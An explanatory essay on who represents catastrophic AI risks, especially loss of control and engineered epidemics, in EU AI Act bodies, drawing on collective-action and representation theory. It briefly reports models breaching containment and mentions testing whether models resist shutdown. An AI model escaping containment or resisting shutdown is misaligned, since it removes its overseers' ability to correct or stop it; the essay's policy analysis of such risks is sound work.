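# Who speaks for risks that have no organized constituency in AI advisory bodies

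## Advisory bodies, balance rules and risks without a constituency

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence (AI) usually take advice on the details from forums, panels and committees. They often choose the members under a balance rule, which divides seats among interests such as industry, small firms, universities and civil society (non-profit organizations outside government and business). Such a rule suits an organized constituency, a group that shares an interest and has a standing organization, money and people to promote it. It is less suited to some of the gravest risks of AI. An epidemic that someone starts with an AI model's help, or an AI system that nobody can stop, would threaten nearly everyone, including people not yet born, but the seat categories don't include a group that broad. Who speaks for these risks, if anyone does, therefore depends partly on the rules of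 appointment.

In June 2026 the European Union filled two new AI bodies, including the Advisory Forum, the stakeholder body that Article 67 of the EU's AI Act provides for. The European Commission had invited applications for the forum in July 2025. According to CADE's *European Commission opens applications for AI Act Advisory Forum* (2025), it wanted members from civil society, academia, industry, small firms and start-ups, with a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests. A hypothetical applicant might work for a small non-profit and have one concern, that people will lose control of advanced AI systems. Since she doesn't run a company or hold a university post, officials would count her as civil society, alongside consumer associations and digital rights groups, whatever her subject. Her subject might still help her, because the Commission also looked for a good mix of expertise,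 including specialists in general-purpose AI, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

In November 2026 the Forum elected one co-chair for its commercial views and one for its non-commercial views, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. If the applicant gets the seat, she would fall on the non-commercial side, under Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, whose work there concerns fundamental rights. That is no reason to expect the Forum to neglect loss of control, and the same meeting covered recent AI incidents and the automation of AI research. But the Commission could have met the balance rule without appointing anyone who had ever thought about that risk.

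### Three kinds of body

What the applicant could do with a seat depends on the kind of body she joins. The Advisory Forum is a stakeholder forum, so its members speak for particular interests. It decides little beyond internal matters, such as its rules of procedure, co-chairs, sub-groups and which outside experts to invite. It may write opinions and recommendations when asked by the Commission or the AI Board, where the member states sit. It has a firmer right to be consulted on technical rules. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026), the Commission must consult the Forum, among others, when it prepares a request for technical standards and when it drafts "common specifications", which are technical rules that the Commission writes itself. The Commission remains free to disagree with the Forum's advice.

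The agenda, too, comes largely from the Commission. At the November meeting the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, presented the work it wanted advice on, and members chose between discussing AI companions and AI agents. A member worried about loss of control could have raised it on her own initiative, either under AI agents or when the Forum discussed its own future work.

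The value of such advice also depends on when it arrives. ECNL, a non-profit law centre, has a staff member on the Forum, so its *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) is not a neutral account. ECNL considers the Forum the only formal body under the Act in which civil society has a mandated role. It also objects that the Commission took nine months after applications closed to finish selecting members. In the meantime, work on the guidelines for prohibited and high-risk uses of AI continued without structured advice from stakeholders.

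Members of an expert panel speak for themselves. Under the European Commission's general rules for expert groups, anyone who joins in a personal capacity must act independently and in the public interest. Article 68 of the AI Act provides for such a panel, called the Scientific Panel. The Commission asked for candidates who had a doctorate or equivalent experience and were independent of any AI provider, and it listed "emerging systemic risks" among the relevant fields. In the Act, a systemic risk is a large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks and be built into many products.

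This panel treats loss of control as ordinary business. In November 2026, members discussed how to scope their work on loss of control, cyber risk, manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. They had already contributed to the questions the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents. The companies had to account for every case in which a model breached containment and say whether any had affected the EU.

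The panel also has a formal power that the Forum lacks. If it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning about that model. This takes a simple majority of the panel's members, under the implementing rules in Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*. The panel cannot make the Commission act on an alert. The Commission "may exercise the powers" it has to assess the matter, according to the text in RGPD's *Article 90 Alerts of systemic risks by the scientific panel*.

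The applicant might well do better here if she has the credentials, but she would sit as a scientist, to judge evidence. Experts can judge how likely a model is to escape its operators, but their expertise doesn't settle how much of that risk the public should have to accept, and no member of the panel has the job of answering that question on the public's behalf.

A standards committee drafts technical rules by consensus. For the AI Act, the main one is JTC 21, a joint committee of two private European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC. *European standardization in flux*, by the political scientists Hennessy and Mügge, reports that members take part through their national standards bodies and come from academia, civil society and industry, with many from the largest technology companies. When a draft is ready, CEN and CENELEC open it to public comment, and their national members then hold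 a formal vote. European Commission officials attend the meetings as non-voting observers. They explain the law and review drafts, but the Commission maintains that it has no power to interfere with the technical content as long as the standard respects the legislation.

JTC 21, the body furthest from government, decides the most because it writes the text, though the Commission can reject the finished version.

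### Harmonised standards and their legal effect

The AI Act states many of its requirements, such as human oversight of high-risk systems, in general terms and leaves the details to harmonised standards. These are European standards that CEN, CENELEC or their telecommunications counterpart ETSI writes at the Commission's request. The Commission assesses each standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a cited standard has a "presumption of conformity", which means that the authorities presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

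Two rulings by the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, show why this matters to people outside the committee. In *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016), the court held that a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal "forms part of EU law", even though a private body wrote it and companies may prove compliance by other means. In *Public.Resource.Org v Commission* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in disclosing such standards and annulled the Commission's refusal to release four of them. CEN and CENELEC accept this result in *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024) but maintain that the copyright survives.

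The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman that nobody outside JTC 21 could find out whom its experts work for. In its reply to the Ombudsman's inquiry, the European Commission read the disclosure ruling narrowly, arguing that drafts, minutes and experts' contributions fall outside it because they have no legal effect. The Commission also opposed applying its expert groups' rules on composition and conflicts of interest to standards committees, because the rules would exclude the companies that build AI systems and therefore much of the technical knowledge. The point about expertise is fair, but outsiders, who can comment on a draft during the public enquiry and read the cited text later, still cannot see the discussions in which a proposed safeguard was rejected. No standard for the AI Act had reached the Official Journal when the Commission replied,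 some time after September 2025.

The Commission's request to JTC 21 also limits the subject matter. It concerns high-risk AI systems, a legal class that covers uses such as screening job candidates. Hennessy and Mügge list the request's ten topics, which include risk management, human oversight, robustness and cybersecurity. A member who cared about loss of control could work on some of these topics, though the request does not start from the most capable models.

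Committee members who have time to argue over a definition can affect which dangers a company has to look for at all. The Commission considered whether an existing international standard on AI management, ISO/IEC 42001, could meet the Act's quality management requirement. It ruled the standard out after concluding that the standard and the Act are based on different understandings of "risk".

### Catastrophic misuse, loss of control and diffuse harm

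Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause mass harm, for example with biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Unlike misuse, it doesn't require anyone to intend harm. It can be brief, as when a model gets out of its test environment and engineers shut it down the same afternoon, but the applicant is worried about a loss of control that nobody can reverse.

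Both risks involve diffuse harm, which is harm spread over so many people that each has little reason to act against it alone. In the textbook cases, each person loses only a little, as when a tariff adds a few cents to the price of sugar. An engineered epidemic can kill people, but each person still has little reason to act alone, because one person's effort barely changes the chance of the epidemic and any benefit goes equally to people who made no effort.

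A risk can be diffuse, in the future or without victims, and it can have any one of these features without the others. People who write about risks with no organized constituency often treat the three as roughly the same complaint.

If a phone company overcharges each of its ten million customers by a euro a month, the harm is widely spread, but it is happening now and the billing records name every customer. A consumer association can take up their case immediately. A small firm's pension fund might be due to run out of money in 2050. That harm is decades away, but it falls on forty people whose names are on the payroll, and their union can bargain for them today. A hospital might learn that its diagnostic software misread three scans last week, but have no record of which ones. The errors have already happened and involve only three patients, but none of them can come forward because they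 don't know their scans were misread.

Each feature makes representation difficult in a different way and calls for a different remedy. Catastrophic misuse could happen soon and harm a large number of people. Nobody can name them in advance, but most are alive today and many can vote, so an official charged with defending future generations is not an obvious remedy. Permanent loss of control would harm people alive today and everyone who came, or would have come, after them. The case for a proxy representative, a person or office appointed to speak for those who cannot choose a spokesperson, is much stronger for these future generations.

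### A test for a missing constituency

A risk that threatens everybody may still have a capable lobby, so its scale alone does not show that it lacks a constituency. It is also necessary to check whether a standing organization exists to press the concern, whether that organization can pay for years of participation, and whether the advisory body's rules recognize it.

Annex III of the EU's standardisation regulation provides for organizations that represent small firms, consumers, the environment and workers in European standard-setting. The European Commission funds these organizations and consults them directly at several stages, including before it sends a standardisation request. By the Commission's figures, the average yearly grant is about €1.37 million for the consumer body ANEC, €833,000 for the environmental coalition ECOS and €366,000 for the European Trade Union Confederation,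 while Small Business Standards received €1.65 million. These sums cover all standard-setting, not only AI. The Commission reports that even with this support, the organizations struggle with the length of the process and the cost of staying in it.

The Advisory Forum offers no such help. Members serve unpaid for two-year terms, renewable once, and CADE lists meetings, working groups and written contributions among their duties. A large company can assign an employee to this work, but at a non-profit with a staff of five it may take up a fair share of one person's year.

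The children's rights group 5Rights, the equality network Equinet and the non-profit Algorithm Audit all take an active part in JTC 21 without Annex III status. An organization without a named category can therefore still participate, but it does not get the operating grant or the early consultation that come with the status.

A yes to all three questions does not guarantee a voice either. ECOS has the organization, the grant and the legal recognition, but the Commission's impression is that it follows the work on AI standards without joining the technical discussions. The test establishes whether somebody could speak for a risk over the years the work takes. Finding out what they say in meetings requires checking each body's record.

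The answers can also differ between bodies for the same organization. The applicant's non-profit exists to press the concern about loss of control, which answers the first question. The answer to the second depends on its donors. On the third, the Advisory Forum would recognize her as civil society. JTC 21, however, has no Annex III place for her subject, and she would first have to persuade a national standards body to appoint her.

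## Theory: why some interests go unrepresented and whether a proxy can speak for them

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that self-interested people in a large group usually won't organize to reach a shared goal, even if they all agree about it and would all be better off for reaching it. He was replying to the political scientist David Truman, who had argued in 1951 that associations arise more or less spontaneously when people who suffer from the same change notice what they share and feel strongly enough to organize. Olson's argument may explain why a non-profit like the applicant's has to live on donations, even though nearly everyone would gain from preventing an AI catastrophe.

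### Olson on the groups that stay silent

Olson's argument depends on what one member gets in return for a contribution. As with the engineered epidemic, one person's effort barely changes the outcome, and people who did nothing share equally in any benefit. Economists call such a benefit a collective good.

Some groups escape the problem because they are small. In what Olson called a "privileged" group, at least one member gains so much that it would pay the whole cost alone. An "intermediate" group has no such member, but people can see who isn't helping, and they may or may not cooperate. In a "latent" group, one person's contribution makes no noticeable difference to anyone, so nobody reacts when someone doesn't contribute. Latent groups act only if someone gives each member a separate reason to join, which Olson called a selective incentive. It can be a threat, as when a union contract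 makes membership a condition of the job, or a benefit for members only.

The American Association of Retired Persons and its twin organization for retired teachers grew from a combined 750,000 or so members in 1965 to 13 million in 1979. The political scientist Jack Walker (1983), in *The Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America*, attributed this growth to medical insurance, tours and discounts. An AI safety organization could sell similar benefits. But it can't protect only its paying members from a runaway AI system, so that protection gives nobody a reason to pay.

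Olson ended his book with large groups that had no effective lobby, among them migrant farm workers, taxpayers and consumers. He also mentioned the "multitudes with an interest in peace", who had no lobby to match the special interests that might occasionally profit from war. The wish to avoid an AI catastrophe is a lot like the wish for peace, because almost everybody has it but nobody has the job of representing it.

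The same reasoning applies inside meetings. Each participant in a large meeting knows that careful preparation will barely change the decision, so may not bother. Olson cited research by John James in a large bank, where the subgroups that took action averaged 6.5 members and the others 14. The bank's secretary explained that small committees were for getting things done and larger ones for collecting points of view. If the same is true of advisory bodies, many of the applicant's colleagues on a big stakeholder forum will probably read closely only what affects their own organizations.

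### A safety rule worth €10 a person

An invented example shows how lopsided the incentives can be. Suppose a proposed EU safety rule for AI would be worth €10 to each of 450 million residents, or €4.5 billion in all, and would cost ten AI firms €100 million each, or €1 billion in all. The rule is clearly worth having. Suppose also that a €1 million campaign can raise or lower its chance of adoption by five percentage points.

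| Who | Stake in the rule | Value of a five-point change in its chances |
|---|---|---|
| One firm | €100 million | €5 million |
| All ten firms | €1 billion | €50 million |
| One resident | €10 | 50 cents |
| All residents | €4.5 billion | €225 million |

A single firm that spends €1 million on the campaign against the rule can expect to save €5 million, so it would pay for the campaign even if the other nine firms contributed nothing. This makes the ten firms a privileged group. A resident who paid for the opposing campaign would get 50 cents back. If all residents split the bill, each would pay about a fifth of a cent, far less than the 50 cents each would gain, but nobody can collect the money.

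*Special Interest Politics*, from the textbook publisher OpenStax, describes an American pollution rule that would cost ten companies $8 million each and give every resident an average benefit of $10. The companies are likely to lobby much harder than the residents. If a resident wrote a letter that raised the rule's chances by one in a million, which is generous, the letter would be worth a thousandth of a cent to that resident. A rational, self-interested resident would therefore spend nothing on influence, while a rational firm might spend millions.

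Even the firms spend less than is best for them as a group. One percentage point is worth €1 million to each firm, so a firm stops spending when another €1 million would buy less than a point. The ten firms together would gain from spending until another €1 million bought only a tenth of a point. Olson expected this shortfall in small groups, and he expected the biggest members to bear a disproportionate share of the cost. A trade association can reduce the firms' shortfall, but residents have a much larger shortfall and no comparable association.

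An epidemic or a permanent loss of control would cost people far more than €10 each. But even if the rule were worth €10,000 to each resident, or €4.5 trillion in total, the letter would still be worth only one cent to its author. Raising the stakes a thousandfold gives society a much stronger reason to act but barely changes a selfish individual's incentive. The firms' owners and staff would be among the victims too, but their safety is a collective good like anybody else's, so it gives the firm little reason to spend less on fighting the rule.

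Olson allowed for an exception in a note on utopian movements. If people expect an infinite benefit, he observed, even a minuscule increase in its probability could justify a contribution. Someone who thinks the survival of all future generations is at stake might reason this way about AI. But Olson wasn't convinced that this was the best explanation of such movements. He also thought that a large group whose benefits exceeded its costs a millionfold would, if it acted at all, provide only a tiny fraction of what was worth providing. On his account, we should expect a few very committed people and far too little effort overall.

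Voting also partly avoids this problem, because it takes so little effort that many people never weigh the effort involved. Weingast's *A Representative Legislature and Regulatory Agency Capture* (1978) presents a model of policy-making in which an agency may serve unorganized groups as long as the issue still affects how they vote. Voting gives these groups some influence over parliaments but much less over advisory bodies, since hardly anyone chooses a candidate because of who sits on a standards committee.

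### Wilson's grid of costs and benefits

The political scientist James Q. Wilson thought the politics of a rule depends on whom it burdens as well as whom it benefits. His grid has four cells, with the names used in DeLong's *Models of Regulation* (1982), a review of a book Wilson edited.

| | Benefits widely spread | Benefits concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| Costs widely spread | Majoritarian politics, as with a general pension paid from taxes | Client politics, as with a subsidy for one product |
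| Costs concentrated | Entrepreneurial politics, as with car safety rules | Interest-group politics, as with a dispute between unions and employers |

The invented safety rule is in the same category as car safety, since ten firms pay and everybody gains. The United States passed car safety laws in the 1960s over the objections of well-organized businesses, although a simple reading of Olson suggests that such laws will fail. Gustavsson (1980), in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics*, sets out Wilson's explanation, which is that politicians have much to win and little to lose by drawing attention to such an issue. They look for an evil, preferably one they can link to a named company, and they avoid compromise because it would weaken the moral appeal. In this account, the entrepreneur is the politician or activist who draws attention to the issue, and the public doesn't have to organize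 first.

For AI, this predicts action after a frightening incident with an identifiable culprit. Catastrophic misuse could be such an incident. A permanent loss of control has no victim or villain before it happens, and legislation afterwards would be too late. Wilson also recognized a drawback of the method, which is that the campaign shapes the remedy as much as any analysis of the problem does, so a law passed in anger about one escaped model might do little about the next.

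Wilson treated adopting a new policy and amending an old one as different kinds of politics. Gustavsson objected that Wilson did not specify the baseline for measuring costs and benefits. If Sweden cuts the marginal tax rate for one income bracket from 65 to 60 per cent, the people involved see a benefit to a few at the expense of the many. Compared with having no income tax, however, those few still bear a cost at the 60 per cent rate.

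The objection matters a great deal for advisory bodies. Suppose the EU adopts the €10 rule, and a committee then considers an exemption that would effectively cancel it. Each firm would get €100 million back and each resident would lose €10. The benefits would now be concentrated and the costs widely spread, which Wilson's grid classifies as client politics, where the beneficiaries prefer to avoid attention. Stakeholder forums and standards committees do most of their work at this later stage, after newspapers have stopped covering the issue. Wilson's grid therefore gives more reason to worry about JTC 21 than about the parliament that passed the AI Act.

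All of this assumes that people know who will bear the costs and who will benefit. The legal scholar Peter Schuck, whom DeLong cites, asked what happens in the common case where nobody knows. AI risk fits that description fairly well. A company that doubts the danger sees large costs and no benefit in a rule, while a company that expects the same rule to keep out smaller rivals may count it as a gain. People who disagree about the facts will put the same rule in different cells.

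### Patrons who pay for the groups

By 1980 Washington had many groups that, on Olson's argument, should have struggled to exist. Walker surveyed national membership associations with an interest in public policy and got usable answers from 564. About a fifth were "citizen groups", which people could join whatever their occupation, and half of these had appeared since 1960. Selective incentives didn't explain them, since only about 15 per cent offered members insurance. Walker wrote that political scientists couldn't explain how interest groups keep going.

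Walker's own explanation was outside money. Of the citizen groups, 89 per cent had received financial help to start, against 34 per cent of groups from the profit-making sector. Most citizen groups continued to need it. In 1980 they got 36 per cent of their revenue from dues and 43 per cent from gifts and grants, while the profit-sector groups got 77 per cent from dues and 3 per cent from gifts and grants. If a foundation covers a group's expenses, it matters much less that most sympathizers contribute nothing. *Resources and Agendas* (2021), an article revisiting Walker's work, describes an interest's ability to organize as dependent on an existing membership base or on access to patronage and other resources.

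This suggests that AI risks may be better represented than Olson's theory predicts, but less evenly. A group can speak for people threatened by loss of control without recruiting any of them if a rich enough donor cares about the subject, and AI safety groups do have philanthropic backers. But donors then have a large say in which dangers are represented. Walker found that 46 per cent of groups with government money wanted more government intervention in society, compared with 21 per cent of the rest, and he took this as circumstantial evidence that agencies fund groups that share their outlook. If private donors choose in the same way, one catastrophic risk may have several institutes working on it while an equally serious one has none.

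Patrons can also withdraw their funding. Students for a Democratic Society, an American radical group, had over 20,000 paying members in 1966 but relied mainly on grants from the car workers' union. When the union stopped paying, the group's staff and central organization collapsed almost immediately. If the applicant's patron withdrew, she might have no salary halfway through a two-year term on the Advisory Forum.

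Governments sometimes create a constituency by legislating. More than half of the 46 groups for the elderly in Walker's sample were founded after 1965, the year the United States introduced Medicare, its public health insurance for older people. The EU could do something similar for AI risk by funding an organization, as it already does for consumers and small firms under Annex III.

### When weak interests win

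Gunnar Trumbull's *Strength in Numbers* (2012) challenges Olson's pessimism most directly. It compares policy battles in several countries over consumer protection, retail, credit, medicines and farming, and argues that diffuse interests win quite often. Trumbull thinks they most need to convince legislators that their aims are more legitimate than industry's. They do so through "legitimacy coalitions", in which activists, regulators and some companies unite around a story about the public good, such as protection from harm.

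Resilience's *The logic of collective action* (2013) relays a summary by Jonathan Rauch of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, of the book's reasons why weak groups can gain influence. People trust weak groups more because they seem less self-interested. Ideology, as well as money, motivates activists. Officials may take up a cause that nobody has organized, as Franklin Roosevelt did with federal pensions before retired people thought of themselves as a political group. And a weak group can ally with a concentrated one, as when consumers side with exporters against tariffs.

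For AI, this suggests that people who want protection from catastrophe could win without a mass movement. Officials responsible for public health or national security might argue for it as part of their jobs. Some companies might also support it, such as those that sell safety testing or insurers that might have to cover the losses. But such allies have their own motives, and a testing company will favour rules that require testing whether or not testing is the best safeguard.

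Trumbull's argument is in some tension with Walker's. A diffuse group gains trust by looking disinterested, but it may need a few very rich donors to keep operating, and opponents will draw attention to them. An AI safety group that solves its funding problem this way could lose some of its legitimacy. The applicant would do well to disclose her funding before someone else does.

Much of Olson's book explains how large groups such as unions and farm organizations managed to organize. He argued that something beyond a shared interest has to bring people together. The victories Trumbull describes are therefore stronger evidence against the belief that diffuse interests nearly always lose than against Olson's claim. The question for the applicant is whether people concerned about AI risk have found something beyond that shared concern to bring them together.

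### What it means to represent someone

Olson admitted that his theory explained little about philanthropic lobbies, which speak for people other than their own supporters. An organization for future generations is one such lobby. Besides the difficulty of raising money, it has to explain in what sense it represents people who don't exist yet.

The standard starting point is the political theorist Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967). On one view she examined, a representative is someone whom others have authorized to act for them, as voters do at an election; on another, it is someone who must answer to them afterwards. Future people can neither authorize a representative nor hold one to account. Pitkin found both views too formal because they leave out what a representative should do while in office. She defined political representation as "acting in the interest of the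 represented, in a manner responsive to them". A proxy could act in the interest of future people, but being responsive to them is harder because they have not yet said anything to respond to.

Pitkin also discussed an older idea that seems to avoid the problem. The eighteenth-century politician Edmund Burke thought that Parliament represented broad interests, such as trade and farming, which existed regardless of what any particular person thought about them. Pitkin called these "unattached interests". Birmingham elected no members in Burke's day, but Bristol did, and since both were trading towns, Bristol's members could look after Birmingham's interest too. Similarly, one might say that there is an interest in humans keeping control of AI, which need not belong to any living person.

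Burke's idea of virtual representation requires interests to be objective enough for a wise representative to discover by reasoning. That is more plausible for an interest in survival than for most political questions. Virtual representation also works best when someone with the same interest has a vote. If Bristol's members neglected trade, its merchants would complain, and Birmingham, which had no members of its own, would benefit. People who will be alive in 2150 cannot complain now, so they depend on living voters who share their interest.

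Michael Saward's *The Representative Claim* (2006) moved the discussion away from elections. In his account, representation happens when someone claims to speak for others and an audience accepts or rejects the claim. A maker offers the audience a subject that stands for an object, which in turn relates to a referent. For example, when the applicant's non-profit puts the applicant forward to the European Commission, the non-profit is the maker, the applicant is the subject, and the Commission is the audience. The object is "our grandchildren" as the non-profit describes them, and the referent is the actual people who will be born.

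Separating the object from the referent is useful because it shows how much the maker of a claim contributes. One group may describe grandchildren who beg us to slow down, and an AI company may describe grandchildren who wish we had cured dementia sooner. Both are making representative claims about the same people. Saward's later work ties a claim's democratic legitimacy to its acceptance by the people it concerns, but future generations cannot accept or reject these claims. So his account explains how an audience can come to see an unelected person as representing future generations, but doesn't give it a good way to choose between the two claims.

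### Designs for a proxy

*Representative Democracy and the Environment* (Andrew Dobson, 1996) proposes reserving some seats in parliament for future generations and having a proxy electorate fill them. Dobson would have drawn this electorate from the sustainability lobby, the environmental organizations whose aims he thought came closest to the interests of future people. The obvious objection is that this gives one political movement extra representation and lets it define what future people want. The same objection would apply to a seat representing loss-of-control risks if only AI safety organizations could vote to fill it.

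Kristian Skagen Ekeli's *Giving a Voice to Posterity* (2005) kept the reserved seats but proposed that every citizen have two votes, one for an ordinary representative and one for a representative of future people. No group would have a privileged vote, but the choice would return to the electorate whose short-sightedness was the reason for the seats. People may vote differently, though, when asked to think about somebody else.

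In *Constitutional Experiments* (2009), Ekeli proposed a design without special representatives. If at least a third of legislators believed that a bill could seriously harm posterity, they could delay it until after the next election or demand a referendum. A third of an advisory body could hardly delay a law, but a modest version of the same protection would be to give a minority on a committee the right to have its objection recorded and answered before a standard moves forward.

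Democracies favour the present, a bias that Dennis Thompson called presentism in *Representing Future Generations* (2010). He proposed that living citizens act as trustees of the democratic process, so that later citizens still have competent control over their collective decisions. The proxy would then protect future people's ability to decide, instead of their predicted preferences, and wouldn't have to guess whether people in 2150 will prefer forests or cities.

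Thompson was writing about democracy in general, but the principle fits loss of control unusually well. If people can no longer correct or stop the AI systems that run their affairs, they have lost what the trustee is meant to protect. The principle fits misuse less well. An engineered epidemic that killed millions but left parliaments working would be a catastrophe for reasons that have little to do with the democratic process.

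### Objections to proxy representation, and replies

In *Can We Represent Future Generations?* (2016), Anja Karnein asks what entitles a proxy to speak for future people, who have given nobody a mandate. Defenders of proxies usually compare them to guardians, whom a court appoints to act for small children without needing the children's consent. The comparison helps, but a guardian's mandate comes from the court. A proxy for future people would likewise hold a mandate from living voters or their government, so it would be more accurate to call the proxy a trustee than a delegate of future people.

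It is also hard to remove a bad proxy. A child can grow up and sue a dishonest guardian, but a proxy for people in 2150 will be long dead by the time they can judge the work. Living institutions can do some of the supervising. For example, parliament could fix the proxy's term, require published reasons and allow dismissal for neglect. But parliament also has a motive to dismiss a proxy for doing the job well. Judges face a similar danger, and constitutions protect them by making removal difficult, which also keeps some mediocre judges in office. I would be surprised if any design for a proxy avoided this tradeoff.

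Nobody knows what future people will want, either, and for many choices this is a serious objection to speaking for them. A proxy who opposed a new reservoir would be guessing about tastes, technology and rainfall. Opposing a lethal epidemic would take much less guessing, because people with almost any plans need to be alive to carry them out. The difficulty returns when reducing a risk means giving up something else of value. If a five-year delay halves some risk but also postpones a cure, the proxy can't decide whether to support it from a concern for survival and health alone.

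Ludvig Beckman raised a different doubt in *Do Global Climate Change and the Interest of Future Generations Have Implications for Democracy?* (2008). Beckman argued that people's democratic claim to take part in making a law depends on being subject to it, and that future people are not subject to today's laws in the relevant sense because they will be able to repeal them. One reply is that being affected by a decision should be enough, but this would give an enormous number of people a say on almost every subject. A narrower reply is that, even under Beckman's test, future people cannot undo every decision. They could repeal a bad rule about AI in hiring but could not reverse a permanent loss of control, so Beckman's argument is weakest for the risk that worries the applicant.

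Karsten Klint Jensen's *Future Generations in Democracy* (2015) asks whether future people need representation at all, or only consideration. Living decision-makers can take future people's interests into account without pretending that anyone speaks for them. A rule could, for instance, require an advisory body to state in every opinion how its advice affects people after 2100. This is simpler than appointing a proxy and avoids questions about the proxy's mandate.

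The practical reply is that when every committee member has both an employer and a duty to consider the future, the duty may shrink to a paragraph added at the end. Someone whose only job is to speak for future people has a reason to read the draft and object. Some countries have created offices to represent future people for roughly this reason. If Jensen's critics are right, a named advocate should change decisions more than a general duty does, and researchers can test that.

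### The victims who are already alive

Much of this argument developed from work on climate change and other harms that build slowly. Many of the potential victims of an AI catastrophe, however, are already alive, so they can authorize a spokesperson and dismiss one who does badly. Pitkin's conditions pose no special difficulty for them, and their obstacle is the collective action problem Olson described.

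The €10 rule costs €1 billion and is worth €4.5 billion to residents alive today, so a committee can recommend it without a theory of what we owe future people. If the rule cost €6 billion, living residents as a whole would lose €1.5 billion, and the case for it would have to rest on benefits to people who come later. An adviser who cites "future generations" to support the €1 billion rule invites a philosophical argument she doesn't need.

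Living people won't always be reliable stand-ins for future people. Suppose that faster AI development offers better medicine and a small chance of permanent disaster. A 75-year-old who might gain ten healthy years could reasonably accept the gamble. Someone born in 2090 would bear the disaster, and might have had the medicine anyway if development had gone more slowly. A separate proxy has the most to add on questions like this, where the two groups' interests diverge and the living cannot represent future people just by pursuing their own interests.

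### How often the silence occurs

These theories don't establish how many important interests actually go unrepresented. Congleton (2015), in *The Logic of Collective Action and beyond*, argues that the number of latent groups in a society depends on politics, technology and culture as well as economic factors and group size. David Bollier writes in Resilience that the internet has made it easy for scattered people to find each other and organize. It has certainly made finding each other easier, but people can still benefit without contributing.

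Olson wanted his theory to be open to refutation, and he named a possible counterexample. The National Farmers Organization was trying to raise prices by persuading farmers to hold back their produce, without offering the business benefits that other farm groups did. Its attempts had failed so far, but lasting success without selective incentives or violence would have been evidence against the theory. A comparable test for AI would be a large organization funded for years by small donations from people who received no selective incentives.

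Interests that never organize are harder to count because they leave few traces. Walker drew his sample from a directory of groups that existed in 1980, so he could not include those that had already folded or had never formed. Trumbull studied policy battles, which occur only when somebody fights for the weaker side. To count the risks that nobody speaks for, a researcher would have to start with a list of risks drawn up without regard to who lobbies on them, then look for each one in the rules, membership lists and minutes of advisory bodies.

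## Legal texts: what balance rules count and what they leave out

Every balance rule requires officials to compare members by some trait, such as employer, opinion or nationality. The choice of trait affects how strong a claim the hypothetical applicant has to a seat, since her only concern is that people will lose control of AI. A rule might require a seat for someone like her, allow one, or make it harder for her to get one. It may treat a colleague who works only on catastrophic misuse differently.

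### Article 67: commercial and non-commercial interests

The European Commission's *Article 67* requires the Commission to balance commercial and non-commercial interests when it appoints the Advisory Forum. Within the commercial group, the Commission must also balance small and medium-sized firms with larger ones.

The Act doesn't require any balance within the non-commercial group. Article 67 mentions both academia and civil society, but the Commission can divide seats between them as it sees fit. It could give every civil society seat to digital rights groups, or every one to AI safety groups. A start-up founder could complain that the Commission had broken the Act if large companies took all the commercial seats, but if rights groups took all the civil society seats, an applicant from outside those groups would have no such complaint.

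The article gives no numbers, so even the founder would struggle in a less extreme case. ECNL objects that registered non-profits hold only about a fifth of the seats, but academics presumably count as non-commercial too, and the text sets no minimum share for civil society.

Members also need "recognised expertise in the field of AI". The applicant can meet this requirement more easily than some people who worry about misuse. An epidemiologist who fears that AI will help someone design a pathogen may understand the danger better than any programmer on the Forum but still have trouble proving expertise in AI.

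A permanent seat is the surest way to guarantee that a subject is represented, because it doesn't depend on who applies. The legislators gave permanent seats to the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, its cybersecurity agency ENISA, and the standards bodies CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. ENISA's field includes attacks on infrastructure, which are one form of catastrophic misuse. No permanent member specializes in epidemics or in loss of control. A seat for the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control would have covered epidemics without changing the balance rule.

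The members elect two co-chairs under the same criteria, so the co-chairs are also split between commercial and non-commercial interests. Articles 40 and 41 require the Commission to consult the Forum as a whole on standards, and Article 67 does not require anyone to pass on a minority's objection. The duty to consult could still matter to the applicant, because Article 40 also provides for standards on the obligations of companies that offer general-purpose models. If the Commission prepared a request for such standards, it would have to consult the Forum, and she could press for tests of whether a model resists shutdown.

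The Commission also aimed for a balance of gender and geography and for coverage of subjects such as general-purpose AI, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*. That helps the applicant, but Article 67 doesn't require these aims, so a later Commission could drop them without changing the law.

### Article 68: expertise in place of interests

The rules for the Scientific Panel don't require a balance of interests. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 68*, the Commission selects members for the scientific or technical expertise that the panel's tasks require. The first of those tasks is to alert the AI Office to possible systemic risks, which include foreseeable harm to public health, safety or society as a whole. A panel would be badly equipped to do this if no member could recognize a dangerous loss of control, so Article 68 comes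 closer than Article 67 to requiring a member who specializes in the applicant's subject. But because systemic risk also includes harm to fundamental rights, the Commission could appoint specialists in discrimination and disinformation and maintain that it had covered systemic risk.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) allows the panel up to 60 members, with at least one and at most three from each EU country and from each of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. If all thirty countries have a qualified candidate, meeting the minimum takes up half of a full panel. A specialist from Malta may therefore have a better chance than a more distinguished one from Germany. The country limits do not apply if they would prevent sufficient coverage of the relevant expertise, so the Commission has some room to choose members for their subject rather than their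 nationality. Everyone else, including British and American researchers, competes for at most twelve seats.

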